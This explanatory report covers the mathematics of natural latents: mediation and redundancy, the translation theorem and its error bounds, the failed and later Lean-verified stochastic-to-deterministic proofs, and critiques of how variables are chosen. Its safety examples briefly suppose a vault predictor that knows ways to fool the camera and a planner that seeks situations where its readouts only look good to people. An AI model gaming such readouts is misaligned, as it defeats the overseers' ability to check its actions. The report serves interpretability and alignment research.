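Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. Redundancy requires functions f₁ and f₂ such that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), which Wentworth and Lorell call a deterministic constraint between the observables. Mediation requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent given the functions' shared value. An exact natural latent exists if and only if some deterministic constraint satisfies this independence condition.

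*Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) connects this condition with information theory from the 1970s, which provides a way to look for the constraint. If we draw a dot for each value of X₁ and each value of X₂, and a line between two dots whose values can occur together, the dots form one or more connected groups. A redundant latent can't change along a line, so it has a single value for each group. The name of the group is the most informative redundant latent. In the three-bit example, there are two groups, one for S = 0 and one for S = 1. The name of the group is a natural latent if X₁ and X₂ are independent within every group, and otherwise no natural latent exists.

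For the umbrellas, all four combinations of wet-weather caution and carelessness can happen, so all the dots belong to one group and only a constant is redundant. There are three ways to measure what the umbrellas share, and they give three different answers:

- The largest redundant latent has an entropy of 0 bits. Peter Gács and János Körner introduced this measure in 1973.
- The mutual information is 0.32 bits.
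- The smallest mediator carries 0.74 bits about the two umbrellas, by a formula that Aaron Wyner proved in 1975. Rain is a mediator of this size.

An exact natural latent exists only if the three measures are equal, and a tiny amount of noise can make them unequal. Suppose X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is a copy of it, except that 1% of the time a fresh coin flip replaces the copy. The mutual information falls from 1 bit to 0.955 bits, but the largest redundant latent falls from 1 bit to 0. *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* states that if variables are jointly Gaussian and none is an exact function of the others, any latent that satisfies redundancy exactly is independent of the whole system.

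Real examples are therefore approximate. The standard one is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a sealed container, where X₁ and X₂ are the positions and velocities of all the molecules in two small regions some distance apart. Each region alone contains enough molecules to estimate the temperature very precisely, so the temperature is almost redundant. Chaotic collisions destroy almost any other connection between the regions, so their detailed states are almost independent given the temperature, which means the temperature also almost mediates.

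The same gas has other mediators and other redundant latents. The complete state of the molecules in one region is a mediator, and so is the temperature together with the result of an unrelated die roll. Whether the gas is hotter than 50°C is redundant but doesn't mediate, because even when we know the gas is above 50°C, measuring one region still gives us information about the other. Either mediator is enough to work out whether the gas is above 50°C, as the theorem requires. According to *Natural Latents: The Math*, a mediator must be large enough to cover everything the regions share, even in part, while a redundant latent can contain only what each region fully reveals on its own.

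Wentworth and Lorell's other examples include systems that change over time. If some part of a system's state almost never changes and everything else becomes thoroughly scrambled, that part is approximately a natural latent between the state now and the state much later. This is close to the situation in the Telephone Theorem, but it no longer requires an infinite limit.

### From Alice and Bob to people and networks

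*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies the theorem to a person and a neural network that predict the same series of numbers. Alice, the person, thinks of the numbers as rolls of a biased die. Bob is a large network with internals that nobody understands. Let X₁ be the first hundred numbers and X₂ the next hundred. The bias of the die mediates between them, and either hundred is enough to estimate it fairly well, so the bias is approximately natural. What a researcher can conclude about a set of activations in the network depends on which conditions they meet:

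- If the activations mediate between the two hundreds, they encode the bias, possibly along with other information.
- If the researcher can estimate the activations from either hundred, the bias determines them. They might contain less than the bias does, such as only how often the die shows a 1 or a 2.
- If both are true, the activations and the bias contain the same information.

To read a human concept from a network, we need the human concept to be natural, but the network's latents only have to mediate, which means they fully explain how the observables depend on each other. People can check whether their own concept is natural without inspecting the network. If it is, they can read the concept from any network whose latents mediate. To understand a concept that the network has and people lack, we need the network's concept to be natural and people's latents to mediate.

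The theorem guarantees only that a function exists, not that the network has a separate variable for the concept. In the three-bit example, suppose Bob stores A and a second bit that is 1 when S and A differ. Neither bit alone gives any information about S, because S is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the bit's value. Together they determine S. They also mediate, because they contain exactly the same information as X₁. All the conditions of the theorem hold, but a researcher who looked at Bob's variables one at a time would learn nothing about S. A real network could spread a concept across thousands of activations in the same way, and the theorem doesn't limit how long the calculation that recovers it might be.

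This problem often affects the recipe in the proof too, because the recipe requires us to get possible values of X₁ from the network and apply our own concept to them. Many networks have no component that turns activations back into pictures or sounds, and building one would itself be a translation problem.

Redundancy also limits what we gain from a translation. If people can see X₁, they can work out the concept without the network. The theorem is more useful when people can see neither X₁ nor X₂, perhaps because both lie in the future, and the network has evidence about them that people lack. People could then read the concept from the network's latents. This works only for concepts that the observables determine. Whether a worker is standing in the aisle may be such a concept, but whether she is worried about her job probably isn't, at least with cameras and badges as the observables.

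Most everyday concepts are probably more complicated than the bias of a die. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* suggests that concepts such as "car", "tree" and "rolling" involve several latents, each natural over different variables, and that a latent is sometimes natural only given the others. The plan is to build such structures out of natural latents and prove similar theorems about them. So far, the translation theorem covers the building blocks of most human concepts, and perhaps a few simple concepts as a whole.

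### When the model predicts better than people do

When a model predicts better than people do, its predictions about the observables no longer match theirs. How much this weakens the argument depends on what information the model has.

The AI may have extra sensors. A commenter on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* noted that AI systems can learn from variables that people can't learn much from. The reply was that the theorem allows this as long as the two agents agree about X₁ and X₂. They can learn from different sources and make different predictions about everything else.

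Suppose the forklift's model makes the same predictions as its supervisors about the camera and the badges until it receives a thermal sensor reading that shows something warm in the aisle. Its predictions for the camera then differ from theirs, but the translation still holds. The theorem gives a function g such that L = g(K) with probability 1 under the model before the reading. If the reading had nonzero probability under the model, updating on it can't give positive probability to an event that had probability 0, so the same function works after the update.

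The exact proof also needs less agreement than Wentworth and Lorell assume. The only prediction it needs from Bob is that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal. In the three-bit example, Bob may know that S is 1 nine times out of ten while Alice still thinks it is a fair bit. He may also have found a connection between A and B that she has missed. His mediator then has to contain more than S to explain that connection, but it must still contain S.

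A more serious problem arises when the model has learned that the two observables can disagree. The supervisors may assume that a badge signal from the aisle means a person is in the picture, while the model may have learned that workers sometimes hang their jackets there with the badges still attached. The constraint is then false under the model's distribution, and the proof fails at the step where the two probabilities combine into a square. The vault has the same problem in a more worrying form, because the predictor has information about ways to fool the camera that people haven't thought of.

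*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives an example in which a small disagreement between two agents does more than a small amount of harm. X₁ is a million-bit message, and X₂ is what arrives at the other end of a channel. One agent is almost certain the channel works, so X₂ is a copy of X₁, and the other is almost certain it delivers random noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions is therefore only about 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny compared with the length of the message.

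For the agent who trusts the channel, the whole message is very nearly a natural latent. For the other agent, an empty latent satisfies redundancy exactly and mediation to within about a billionth of a bit. Their natural latents therefore differ by a million bits. With a longer message and a suitable choice of probability, we could make this gap as large as we like relative to the divergence. So no general theorem can guarantee that agents whose predictions are a few bits apart will have similar natural latents. The 2025 theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes the predictions match exactly.

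Some commenters doubted that this is a defect. One pointed out that a single paper can overturn a scientist's picture of the brain, so a little evidence should sometimes change which concepts a mind uses. Another suggested that a sensible agent would keep a separate set of concepts for each theory of the channel and try to learn which theory is true. Both replies make the example less strange, but neither restores the guarantee. A company would still have to show that the disagreement between its model and its staff isn't of this kind.

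One possible repair is to choose the latents more carefully. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* builds each agent's latent by resampling, a procedure Wentworth used in 2022. In the channel example, the resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal about the messages, but the agents now agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value of the latent implies about the messages. A later addition to the post proves a general bound for latents built this way, though the bound weakens as the number of observables grows.

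Wentworth and Lorell's discussion of scientific progress suggests where the agreement assumption is reasonable. A new theory usually predicts some things better than the old one, as general relativity does compared with Newtonian gravity. The old theory's concepts carry over where its predictions were already right, provided that those concepts are natural there and that the new theory's latents explain how the observables are connected. Human concepts should carry over to a very capable model under the same conditions.

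A new environment raises a similar problem. If both agents had already considered smoke in the warehouse possible, and the translation was exact, it will still be exact when the smoke arrives. If the model had given the new conditions no probability, the theorem doesn't apply to them. Developers could treat clear days and smoky days as a mixture of two distributions. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* proves that if a latent remains natural as the proportions of the mixture vary, it is natural on clear days and on smoky days separately. Developers would still have to know in advance which conditions to include.

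### When a network's internal state mediates

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latents mediate and don't prove that any particular kind of network has latents that do, but we can show it for some networks. Suppose a network receives X₁ and predicts X₂, and all its information about X₁ passes through a single layer. If its output is the correct probability distribution for X₂, the activations in that layer must contain all the information X₁ provides about X₂. X₁ and X₂ are then independent given the activations, so the layer mediates and every natural latent over X₁ and X₂ is a function of it. In the three-bit example, a network that receives S and A and has to predict S and B must keep S but can discard A.

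This argument fails for networks that do something else. A network that sees both pairs and only has to output whether A and B match can discard S before its last layer. Information can also bypass a layer. A language model can use the earlier text each time it predicts a word, so it doesn't need to store all the relevant information in one place. And if the network predicts X₂ badly, its activations may be missing some of what X₁ reveals.

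Researchers can try to measure whether a given layer mediates between X₁ and X₂. *Natural Latents: The Math* defines a latent by the probability of each of its values given the observables. Activations that a network computes from X₁ and X₂ fit this definition, so a researcher can run the network on many examples and estimate how much mutual information remains between X₁ and X₂ given the activations. This is difficult for camera pictures because almost every picture produces its own pattern of activations. If each pattern occurs only once in the data, the researcher can't see whether X₁ and X₂ still vary together when the pattern is fixed.

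She may learn little even from a good measurement, because a state that stores every sensor reading always mediates, and so does a state that stores only a copy of X₁.

The size of the mediator therefore matters. If L is natural and K mediates, then L is a function of K, so H(K) = H(L) + H(K | L). The last term is the information K contains beyond the concept. It is 0 bits if Bob stores only S, 1 bit if he stores X₁, and 2 bits if he stores everything. If a mediator's entropy is no greater than the natural latent's, this term is zero and the two are the same up to relabelling. In the three-bit example, a mediator with only 1 bit of entropy must be S, or S with the labels 0 and 1 swapped.

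For this reason, a network with a narrow bottleneck would be much stronger evidence for a shared concept than one with room to store its whole input. Wentworth and Lorell expect limited capacity to push real systems towards natural latents, because a system that must predict some observables from others through a narrow channel has to send at least the natural latent and has little reason to send anything else. They also expect a system that must cope with losing any one input to keep track of information it can get from several. They offer both as intuitions about what training will tend to produce, not as part of the theorem.

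## Approximate and random latents

Real concepts rarely satisfy mediation and redundancy exactly, so the translation theorem is useful in practice only if it limits the error caused by small violations of these conditions.

Wentworth and Lorell measure each failure in bits. The mediation error of Bob's latent K is I(X₁; X₂ | K), the mutual information that remains between the observables once we know K. The redundancy errors of Alice's latent L are H(L | X₁) and H(L | X₂), the uncertainty about L that remains after we see one observable. The translation error is H(L | K), the uncertainty about L for someone who knows K, and it is at most the sum of the other errors:

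H(L | K) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | K) + H(L | X₁) + H(L | X₂).

They prove this with diagrams, but it also follows from two steps of algebra. The uncertainty about L given K has two parts. Knowing X₁ would remove the first part, I(L; X₁ | K), and leave the second, which is at most H(L | X₁). The first part is at most the information X₁ gives about X₂ and L together, given K, which is I(X₁; X₂ | K) + I(X₁; L | K, X₂). The last term is at most H(L | X₂), which gives the bound.

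The converse also holds in the approximate case. X₁ and X₂ are each a perfect mediator, so if every mediator determines Alice's latent to within ε bits, each of her redundancy errors is at most ε.

### Two batches of a thousand flips

In the paper's worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which just records whether most of the flips were heads. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. Let X₁ and X₂ be the two batches, K the bias, and L the median of X₁.

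The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. X₁ determines its own median, so that redundancy error is also zero. X₂ usually has the same median, but not always. A short program that sums over all possible pairs of head counts gives H(L | X₂) as 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell use this larger figure for both redundancy errors, so their bound is 2 × 0.058, about 0.12 bits. They leave it as an exercise to show that tracking the two errors separately gives a bound of 0.058 bits. A normal approximation to the number of heads, which is not in the paper, gives an actual translation error of about 0.041 bits.

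The median is not a natural latent here because it is nearly redundant but doesn't mediate. The same is true of whether the gas is hotter than 50°C. The bound still applies to the median, because it requires only that L be redundant and that K mediate.

The size of the errors also depends on how we group the data. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two observables of 500 rolls each, because 500 rolls give a lot of information about the die's bias, while a single roll gives little.

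### From bits to mistakes

A safety engineer needs to know how often the translation will be wrong. Wentworth and Lorell don't convert bits into error rates, so the conversion and figures below are this report's own calculations.

Suppose that, given the network's activations, the probability that a person is in the aisle is p, and p is at most ½. The best guess is "nobody", and it is wrong with probability p. The entropy of the answer is 0 bits when p is 0 and 1 bit when p is ½. In between, the entropy curve lies above the straight line joining those points, so the entropy is at least 2p. The chance of a mistake is therefore at most half the entropy. The same holds if p is more than ½, with "somebody" as the best guess, and it also holds for concepts with more than two values. Averaging over all the activations gives

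P(best guess is wrong) ≤ ½ × H(L | K).

A bound of 0.12 bits therefore allows mistakes in up to 6% of cases. In Carol's example the actual rate is about 1.3%, and about 88% of the mistakes come from the 4% of coins that land heads between 48% and 52% of the time. For a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, fewer than one guess in a thousand is wrong.

The bound limits only the average error, so we can't use it to identify the inputs where the translation fails. A translation that is perfect on 88% of inputs and no better than a coin toss on the other 12% also has an error of 0.12 bits. Those 12% might be the moments when smoke fills the warehouse. If smoke is present only 1% of the time, the bound allows an average error of up to 12 bits in smoke, which is too loose to constrain the answer to a yes-or-no question.

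Rare events make this worse. If somebody is in the aisle 1% of the time, the entropy of "is anyone there?" is 0.08 bits. Activations that carry no information about people would then satisfy a bound of 0.12 bits, and so would a detector that always reports an empty aisle, which would be right 99% of the time but miss every person. We therefore need to compare a translation error with the entropy of the concept to judge whether the error is small. To guarantee at most one mistake in a million with this kind of bound, the company would need to reduce the total error to two millionths of a bit.

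Errors also add up across concepts. If a description of the warehouse uses ten latents, each with a bound of 0.12 bits, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 60%. These figures are also averages over the situations that the agents expect. A system that searches for plans whose readouts look good to people, like the one that guards the vault, may find the situations where the readouts are wrong.

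### Two bits that agree 90% of the time

The coin example works well because you can estimate the bias accurately from 1,000 flips. It is harder with only two weak signals of the same thing. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are fair bits that agree 90% of the time. As with the umbrellas, only a constant is exactly redundant, and a constant doesn't mediate between X₁ and X₂ because it leaves all 0.53 bits of their mutual information unexplained, so no exact natural latent exists.

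Suppose Alice's latent is X₁. It mediates perfectly and X₁ determines it, but someone who sees only X₂ has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. Under the theorem, a best guess of Alice's latent could then be wrong up to 23% of the time. If Bob's latent is X₂, the actual error rate of his guess is 10%.

A third candidate is whether a person is in the aisle. Suppose someone is there half the time, and X₁ and X₂ are two sensors that each give the wrong answer 5.3% of the time, independently of each other. The sensors then agree 90% of the time, and whether a person is there mediates exactly. But neither sensor determines this latent. Each leaves 0.30 bits of uncertainty about it, so it looks worse than a copy of X₁.

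We could also define the redundancy error as how much more the other sensor would tell us about L after we have seen one, instead of how uncertain we still are about L. This makes the error smaller, at only 0.17 bits. The table gives each latent's total error, including the mediation error, under both definitions. All the figures for this example come from direct calculation, not from a published source.

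| Latent | Total error, by remaining uncertainty | Total error, by what the other sensor adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A constant | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| A copy of X₁ | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Whether a person is there | 0.60 bits | 0.34 bits |

### Deterministic and stochastic latents

The two definitions of redundancy give two kinds of natural latent. A deterministic natural latent has small H(L | X₁) and H(L | X₂), so either observable nearly determines it. A stochastic natural latent has small I(L; X₁ | X₂) and I(L; X₂ | X₁), so either observable gives nearly as much information about it as both do together. Both kinds must also mediate between X₁ and X₂. Every deterministic natural latent is also stochastic, because once one observable is known, the other can't give more information about L than the uncertainty that remains.

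A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) illustrated the difference between stochastic and deterministic latents with a temperature that affects whether a mirror fogs and whether skin has goose pimples. Neither sign helps to predict the other once the temperature is known, and seeing both signs reveals almost nothing more about the temperature than seeing one. The temperature is therefore approximately a stochastic natural latent, although someone who has seen both signs still doesn't know the exact temperature. A deterministic version would be coarser, such as whether it is warm enough for the mirror to fog.

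A stochastic natural latent can even contain pure noise. Attaching the result of an unrelated coin flip to any natural latent produces another stochastic natural latent, because the new latent still mediates between the observables and neither observable adds any information about the flip. But if Alice's latent includes a private coin flip, nobody else's latent could determine the result.

For this reason, the guarantee for stochastic latents is weaker. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell proved only that Alice's latent is a stochastic function of Bob's. Given Bob's latent, the observables provide no further information about hers. Bob can draw a value of her latent with the right probabilities, but he may not be able to determine its actual value. If all the warehouse sensor data leave a 50% chance that someone is in the aisle, a perfect translation of this kind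 does too.

That version also needed the two agents' latents to be independent given the observables. Otherwise the noise in Alice's latent might depend on the noise in Bob's in ways the observables don't reveal. Alice can always meet this condition by redrawing her latent from its distribution given the observables, using fresh random numbers. When the three conditions held only approximately, the bound was twice the sum of their errors.

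Deterministic latents avoid these complications. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* introduced them by July 2024, with a much shorter proof and better bounds. But they are less general, unless a good deterministic latent exists whenever a good stochastic one does.

### The proof that failed

If a stochastic natural latent exists with no error, so does a deterministic one. When we link the values that can occur together, as before, the name of the connected group is a deterministic natural latent. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that this remains approximately true when there are errors, with the deterministic errors no more than about two or three times the stochastic ones.

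They announced their own proof on 22 August. Its first step came from a post published the day before, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. In the bathroom example, this step replaces the actual temperature with one drawn from the probabilities implied by the mirror. Once we know the state of the mirror, the skin provides no further information about this new temperature, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. The post claimed that the other condition would still hold approximately, with an error at most a fixed multiple of the original errors.

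The rest of the proof concerned latents for which no error could be reduced without increasing another. According to the proof, if one of these satisfied a redundancy condition exactly, many of its values would imply identical probabilities for one of the observables. Merging those values would not increase any error and would produce a deterministic latent.

Two other researchers, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, had planned to try for the bounty. They studied the proof instead, hoping to improve the bound, and after about 20 hours they found that the resampling step was wrong. With Lorell's help they strengthened their counterexamples until the error after resampling could be any multiple of the error before it. Some of the counterexamples used outcomes with probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹. Wentworth and Lorell at first thought there was a more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to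 a large part of their theory.

By the end of October, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) had proved a version of the step with a different measure of error. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average, so it never exceeds 1 bit, whereas the Kullback-Leibler divergence has no upper limit. The new proof did not repair the original one, which used Kullback-Leibler divergence throughout.

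The counterexamples disproved the step but not the conjecture. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen (2026) searched by computer for pairs of observables where the best deterministic latent was much worse than the best stochastic one. The largest ratio of total errors they found was about 1.82 with two values per observable and about 1.79 with three, though the three-value search was less reliable because the optimiser often got stuck. They also came close to a proof for fair bits.

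They also considered a simple way to prove the conjecture. A constant, a copy of X₁ and a copy of X₂ are always available as deterministic latents, so it would be enough to show that no stochastic latent does much better than the best of these three. A commenter pointed out that this approach fails when the observables share some bits exactly and also have private ones. In the earlier example where X₁ is (S, A) and X₂ is (S, B), using the shared bit S as the latent gives no error, while the constant and the two copies each give an error of 1 bit.

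### What the 2025 paper needed from it

The paper on the translation theorem appeared two weeks after the failed proof and several weeks before anyone found the flaw, but none of its theorems depends on that proof. Wentworth and Lorell define redundancy deterministically from the start, and the error bound, the three corollaries, the "if and only if" result and the coin example all follow from that definition.

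The failed proof mattered to the choice of definition. When Wentworth and Lorell announced the proof, they wrote that they expected to largely abandon stochastic latents and would rewrite the March paper accordingly. Without the proof, they had no general reason to think they could abandon stochastic latents without losing something important.

The paper's informal examples are also less well supported than its theorems. It calls the bias of a die an approximate natural latent over two sets of rolls. But the rolls can't determine the bias to twenty decimal places, so only a rounded bias can be approximately deterministic. If we round too finely, the last digit remains uncertain, and if we round too coarsely, the two sets of rolls are still correlated given the rounded bias. The paper doesn't calculate whether any rounding keeps both errors small.

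### The 2026 proof

A notice at the top of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* now links to a replacement proof, which Lorell published on 11 August 2026. He had spent about a month getting large language models to write it in Lean, a programming language in which a small program checks every step of a proof. The theorem concerns any two observables with finitely many values. It states that there is a function Γ of the pair (X₁, X₂) such that, for every latent V,

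I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁; X₂ | V) + I(V; X₁ | X₂) + I(V; X₂ | X₁)],

where C = 1771. The left side is the total deterministic error of Γ, and the bracket on the right is the total stochastic error of V. The same C works for every distribution, however many values the observables have.

The constant in the failed proof was 9, and Lorell expects the true value to be near 2. In the discussion of the new proof, contributors reported reducing the constant to 698 and then to 96. Another contributor reported a proof that the constant can't be below 1.948, which is higher than the worst ratio in Harwood and Gillen's searches.

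Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is the one its author meant to prove. One commenter raised this concern. Another had written his own formal statement of the conjecture, without AI, before Lorell's proof appeared. He connected the proof to his statement and passed the result through a stricter checking program. This is good evidence that the theorem is true, but nobody seems to understand why yet. Lorell declined to write the proof out in prose and said he hadn't studied its internals very carefully.

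The theorem limits the sum of the errors, but a commenter would have preferred a version that holds the mediation error fixed and limits only the redundancy errors. The AI model Claude Opus 5 supplied a counterexample to that version, using the two bits that agree 90% of the time. Let V reveal X₁ with probability 1% and otherwise be blank. Its mediation error is 0.526 bits, and its redundancy errors total only 0.005 bits. A constant latent has a slightly higher mediation error, 0.531 bits, so a deterministic latent that matches V's mediation error can't be constant. Every other function of the two bits has redundancy errors of at least 0.47 bits, about a hundred times V's total. This ratio grows without limit as V reveals X₁ more rarely. The commenter accepted that the stronger version was false and began work on a weaker one.

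The same commenter later reported a Lean proof, written mainly by GPT-5.6, for any number of observables, with a constant that depends on how many there are. He also said he doubted the problem was especially important to the wider natural abstractions programme, whereas Wentworth and Lorell had expected the result to be foundational for nearly all their later work on natural latents.

One intended use of the theorem is testing data. Stochastic natural latents are fairly easy to look for, because it is enough to find three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. The theorem then implies that a deterministic latent also exists. But with a constant of 1771, the measured errors have to be extremely small for the result to be useful. For two yes-or-no observables, either a constant latent or a copy of one observable always has a total error of at most half a bit, so the theorem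 improves on that only if the stochastic errors add up to less than about 0.0003 bits. Reducing the theorem's constant to 96 would raise that threshold to about 0.005 bits. The two warehouse sensors, at 0.34 bits, are far above both thresholds.

Even a small constant would not guarantee a translation of the concept people started with. The theorem establishes that some Γ exists, but doesn't give a way to find it or show how closely it resembles V. In the bathroom example, V is the temperature and Γ is probably whether the mirror fogs. If the safety limit is well above the temperature at which the mirror fogs, we can't use an accurate translation of Γ to determine whether the room has reached that limit.

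## Dependence on the choice of variables, and rival theories of shared concepts

The guarantees for natural latents apply only after someone has divided the world into variables X₁ and X₂, and some divisions leave no redundant information.

Suppose two particles of equal mass are joined by a short spring and free to slide along a track. Their centre of mass follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The gap between them averages 10 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, and doesn't depend on where the pair is. If the observables are the two positions, they share about 5.6 bits, and either position is usually enough to tell which metre of track the pair is on. Physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and its gap instead. We can calculate either description from the other, so they contain the same information. But the centre of mass and the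 gap are independent, so they share 0 bits, and the only latent that both determine is a constant.

Two agents can assign the same probability to every state of the world and still have different natural latents, because they divide the world into different variables. Three independent coin flips, S, A and B, give an exact example. If one agent's variables are the pairs (S, A) and (S, B), its natural latent is S. If the other agent's variables are S and the pair (A, B), they are independent of each other, and only a constant is a natural latent.

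Copying a variable has the opposite effect. In the resampling version of the theory, information survives if the other variables are enough to restore it. If a laboratory saves every sensor reading twice and counts the backups as extra observables, all the information survives, including the noise in each sensor. If it merges all the readings into one variable, no information survives, because there are no other variables to restore it from. Merging can also change which concepts are natural in the warehouse. If the company merges the camera picture and the badge signal into one observable and uses the microphone as the other, whether someone is in the aisle is no longer redundant, because the microphone misses workers who stand still.

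Jenner and colleagues listed the theory's dependence on the choice of variables among their main criticisms of it. Calling a concept natural without naming the observables means very little, because any quantity is natural if the observables are two copies of it.

Wentworth replied that physics determines how to divide the world into variables. Influences pass between neighbouring regions of space and time, so the sensible variables to use are the states of small local patches. An agent's senses normally keep those patches separate, and it would have no reason to combine the states of five distant patches into one variable. The only remaining choice is how to describe each patch, which is harmless because relabelling the values of X₁ doesn't change the information it shares with X₂. For tightly linked variables, he suggested resampling small groups of variables together.

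One of the three reviewers was not convinced. It is reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, yet the centre of mass depends on every particle. A series of local changes of variable can also mix variables that are far apart, if each change mixes a few neighbouring variables and the neighbourhoods overlap.

Locality favours the two positions when the particles are far apart. It helps less when both particles fall within the same patch, because the theory does not specify how large a patch should be. Also, the observables in a safety argument are sensor readings rather than regions of space, and a single camera picture combines light from the whole aisle.

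All this is a bigger problem for the claim that minds share concepts than for a test of one network. The forklift company can choose its own observables and test the network over them, whether or not the network uses the same division. But it can't assume that an untested network will satisfy mediation.

### Concepts at finite distances

Wentworth's early results concerned information that survives an infinite number of steps. Suppose a one-bit signal passes along a chain of watchtowers, and each relay has a 1% chance of flipping it. After ten relays, the message still carries 0.56 bits of information about the original signal. After a hundred it carries 0.013 bits, and in the limit it carries none. A theory based on the limit therefore doesn't count this signal as an abstraction, even though it is still useful to people near the tenth tower.

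Wentworth accepted Jenner and colleagues' objection to infinite limits and admitted that the finite case had turned out to be harder than he expected when he wrote most of the reviewed posts.

Natural latents avoid the limit, but someone still has to choose how far apart the observables are, and each distance gives a different shared latent. Let X₁ be the sky over a town at noon. If X₂ is the same sky a minute later, the two share the shape of almost every cloud. If X₂ is the sky a day later, they may share only a weather system, and if it is the sky a year later, they may share only the climate and the season.

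People do have words for clouds, weather systems and climates, which gives the hypothesis some support. But discrete concepts would require the shared information to fall in steps as the distance grows, with long stretches where it hardly changes. Agents who looked at slightly different distances within one stretch would then arrive at the same concept. If the information declines smoothly, as it does along the watchtowers, no distance is special. Researchers could look for such steps in simulations.

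### Concepts that depend on the observer

Critics of the hypothesis argue that an agent's senses, resources and goals also shape its concepts. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", however long it explores. These critics think that when two systems share concepts, it is mostly because the systems are alike.

To isolate the effect of goals, they imagine a game on a six-by-six grid of squares, each black or white at random. A player moves a cursor and flips squares one at a time. One player earns a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. Another earns a point for every black square in the middle block of sixteen and every white square on the rim. If the players were programs with the same senses and the same limited memory, the first would probably learn the concept "top half" and the second "middle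 block". A program with plenty of memory could do without either concept by storing the right colour for each of the 36 squares.

Defenders could restrict the hypothesis to systems with similar senses, surroundings, resources and goals, but each added condition brings it closer to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

Under the theory of natural latents, the critics are right about the starting board. Its squares are independent, so the only natural latent over them is a constant, and only the scoring rule gives anyone a reason to group them. This changes when the players are part of what an observer has to predict. Suppose an observer sees perfectly finished boards without knowing who produced each one. The two players' boards differ on 18 squares, ten along the upper part of the rim and eight in the lower half of the middle block. The colour of any one of these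 squares reveals who was playing, and the player's identity fixes the colours of all the others. The player's identity is therefore a natural latent over the 18 squares, whatever the observer's goals are.

Wentworth expects narrow systems to differ in which of an environment's natural abstractions they use, and to overlap more when their senses and goals are similar. He thinks a fully general system must be able to use nearly all of them, though it may learn some only when it needs them. He allows that a system could model the world in other ways, such as by simulating everything at the quantum level. But that would take exponentially more computation, and other unnatural methods might take exponentially more data, so he expects nearly all highly capable systems to use natural abstractions.

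This defence risks making the hypothesis impossible to refute, since a defender can always answer that a system which lacks some concept isn't general enough. But Wentworth makes a prediction that could fail even for weaker agents. He expects the abstractions to form a discrete set, so agents shouldn't use a continuum of them. A collection of networks that each tracked a different mixture of a gear's speed and temperature would count against this prediction, though two game players with different but equally sharp categories would be consistent with it.

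A difference in senses usually hinders translation more than a difference in goals. If colour doesn't affect anything that a black-and-white picture shows, it can't be computed from the picture. The player who cares about the middle block can still see the whole board, and if it remembers the board, a few lines of code can count the black squares in the top half. Its goal hinders translation when its memory is limited and it keeps only the totals that affect its own score.

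Humans learned what a honeybee's dance means even though our senses and goals differ from a bee's, but this took years of study by people who wanted to understand bees. This example is encouraging for developers who are willing to work on each translation between AI and human concepts, but it offers much less support for the hope that those concepts will match by default.

### The choice behind the temperature of a gas

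In Wentworth's standard example, the large-scale summary of a gas is a fact about the gas, and would be the same for a human, an alien or a superintelligence. In 2026 a critic disputed even this case using the philosophy of physics. To get from the motions of molecules to thermodynamics, physicists have to choose a coarse-graining, a rule for treating many microscopic states as one.

Entropy in physics illustrates the problem. In Ludwig Boltzmann's definition, the entropy of a gas depends on how many microscopic states fit its large-scale description. There are infinitely many such states because positions and speeds vary continuously, so physicists coarse-grain, which means they divide the possibilities into small cells and count the cells. Within classical physics, they can choose the cell size freely. J. Willard Gibbs's definition uses the exact probabilities of the microscopic states,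 and the entropy of an isolated gas then stays constant, rising only if someone coarse-grains. The critic concludes that other observers could choose other rules and get different large-scale variables.

The size of the cells matters less than this suggests, because thermodynamics mostly depends on differences in entropy. A particle that could be anywhere in a box of 1,000 cells has an entropy of log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits, and in a box twice as large it has 10.97 bits. If we make the cells a thousand times smaller, the figures become 19.93 and 20.93 bits, but the difference is still exactly 1 bit.

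The choice of large-scale variables is a more serious problem, but the conditions on natural latents limit which variables qualify. An observer could group the states of a gas by whether the number of molecules in the left half is odd or even. But no one can tell which from a small region of the gas, and it changes whenever a molecule crosses the middle. The grouping therefore fails the redundancy condition for everyone who agrees on the observables, whereas temperature comes close to satisfying it.

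The choice of place and time still matters. If two tanks of gas are joined by a very narrow pipe, someone predicting the gas over a few seconds needs two temperatures, one for each tank, but over a few days one temperature is enough. An observer with a different sense of time could therefore have a different natural latent for the same tanks, which is again the problem of how far apart the observables should be.

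The critic also points out that temperature has no single microscopic basis, since a gas of molecules and a gas of photons both have a temperature. This is a problem for anyone who identifies temperature with the average energy of molecules, but less so for natural latents, because the theory defines a latent by its relation to the observables and not by what it is made of.

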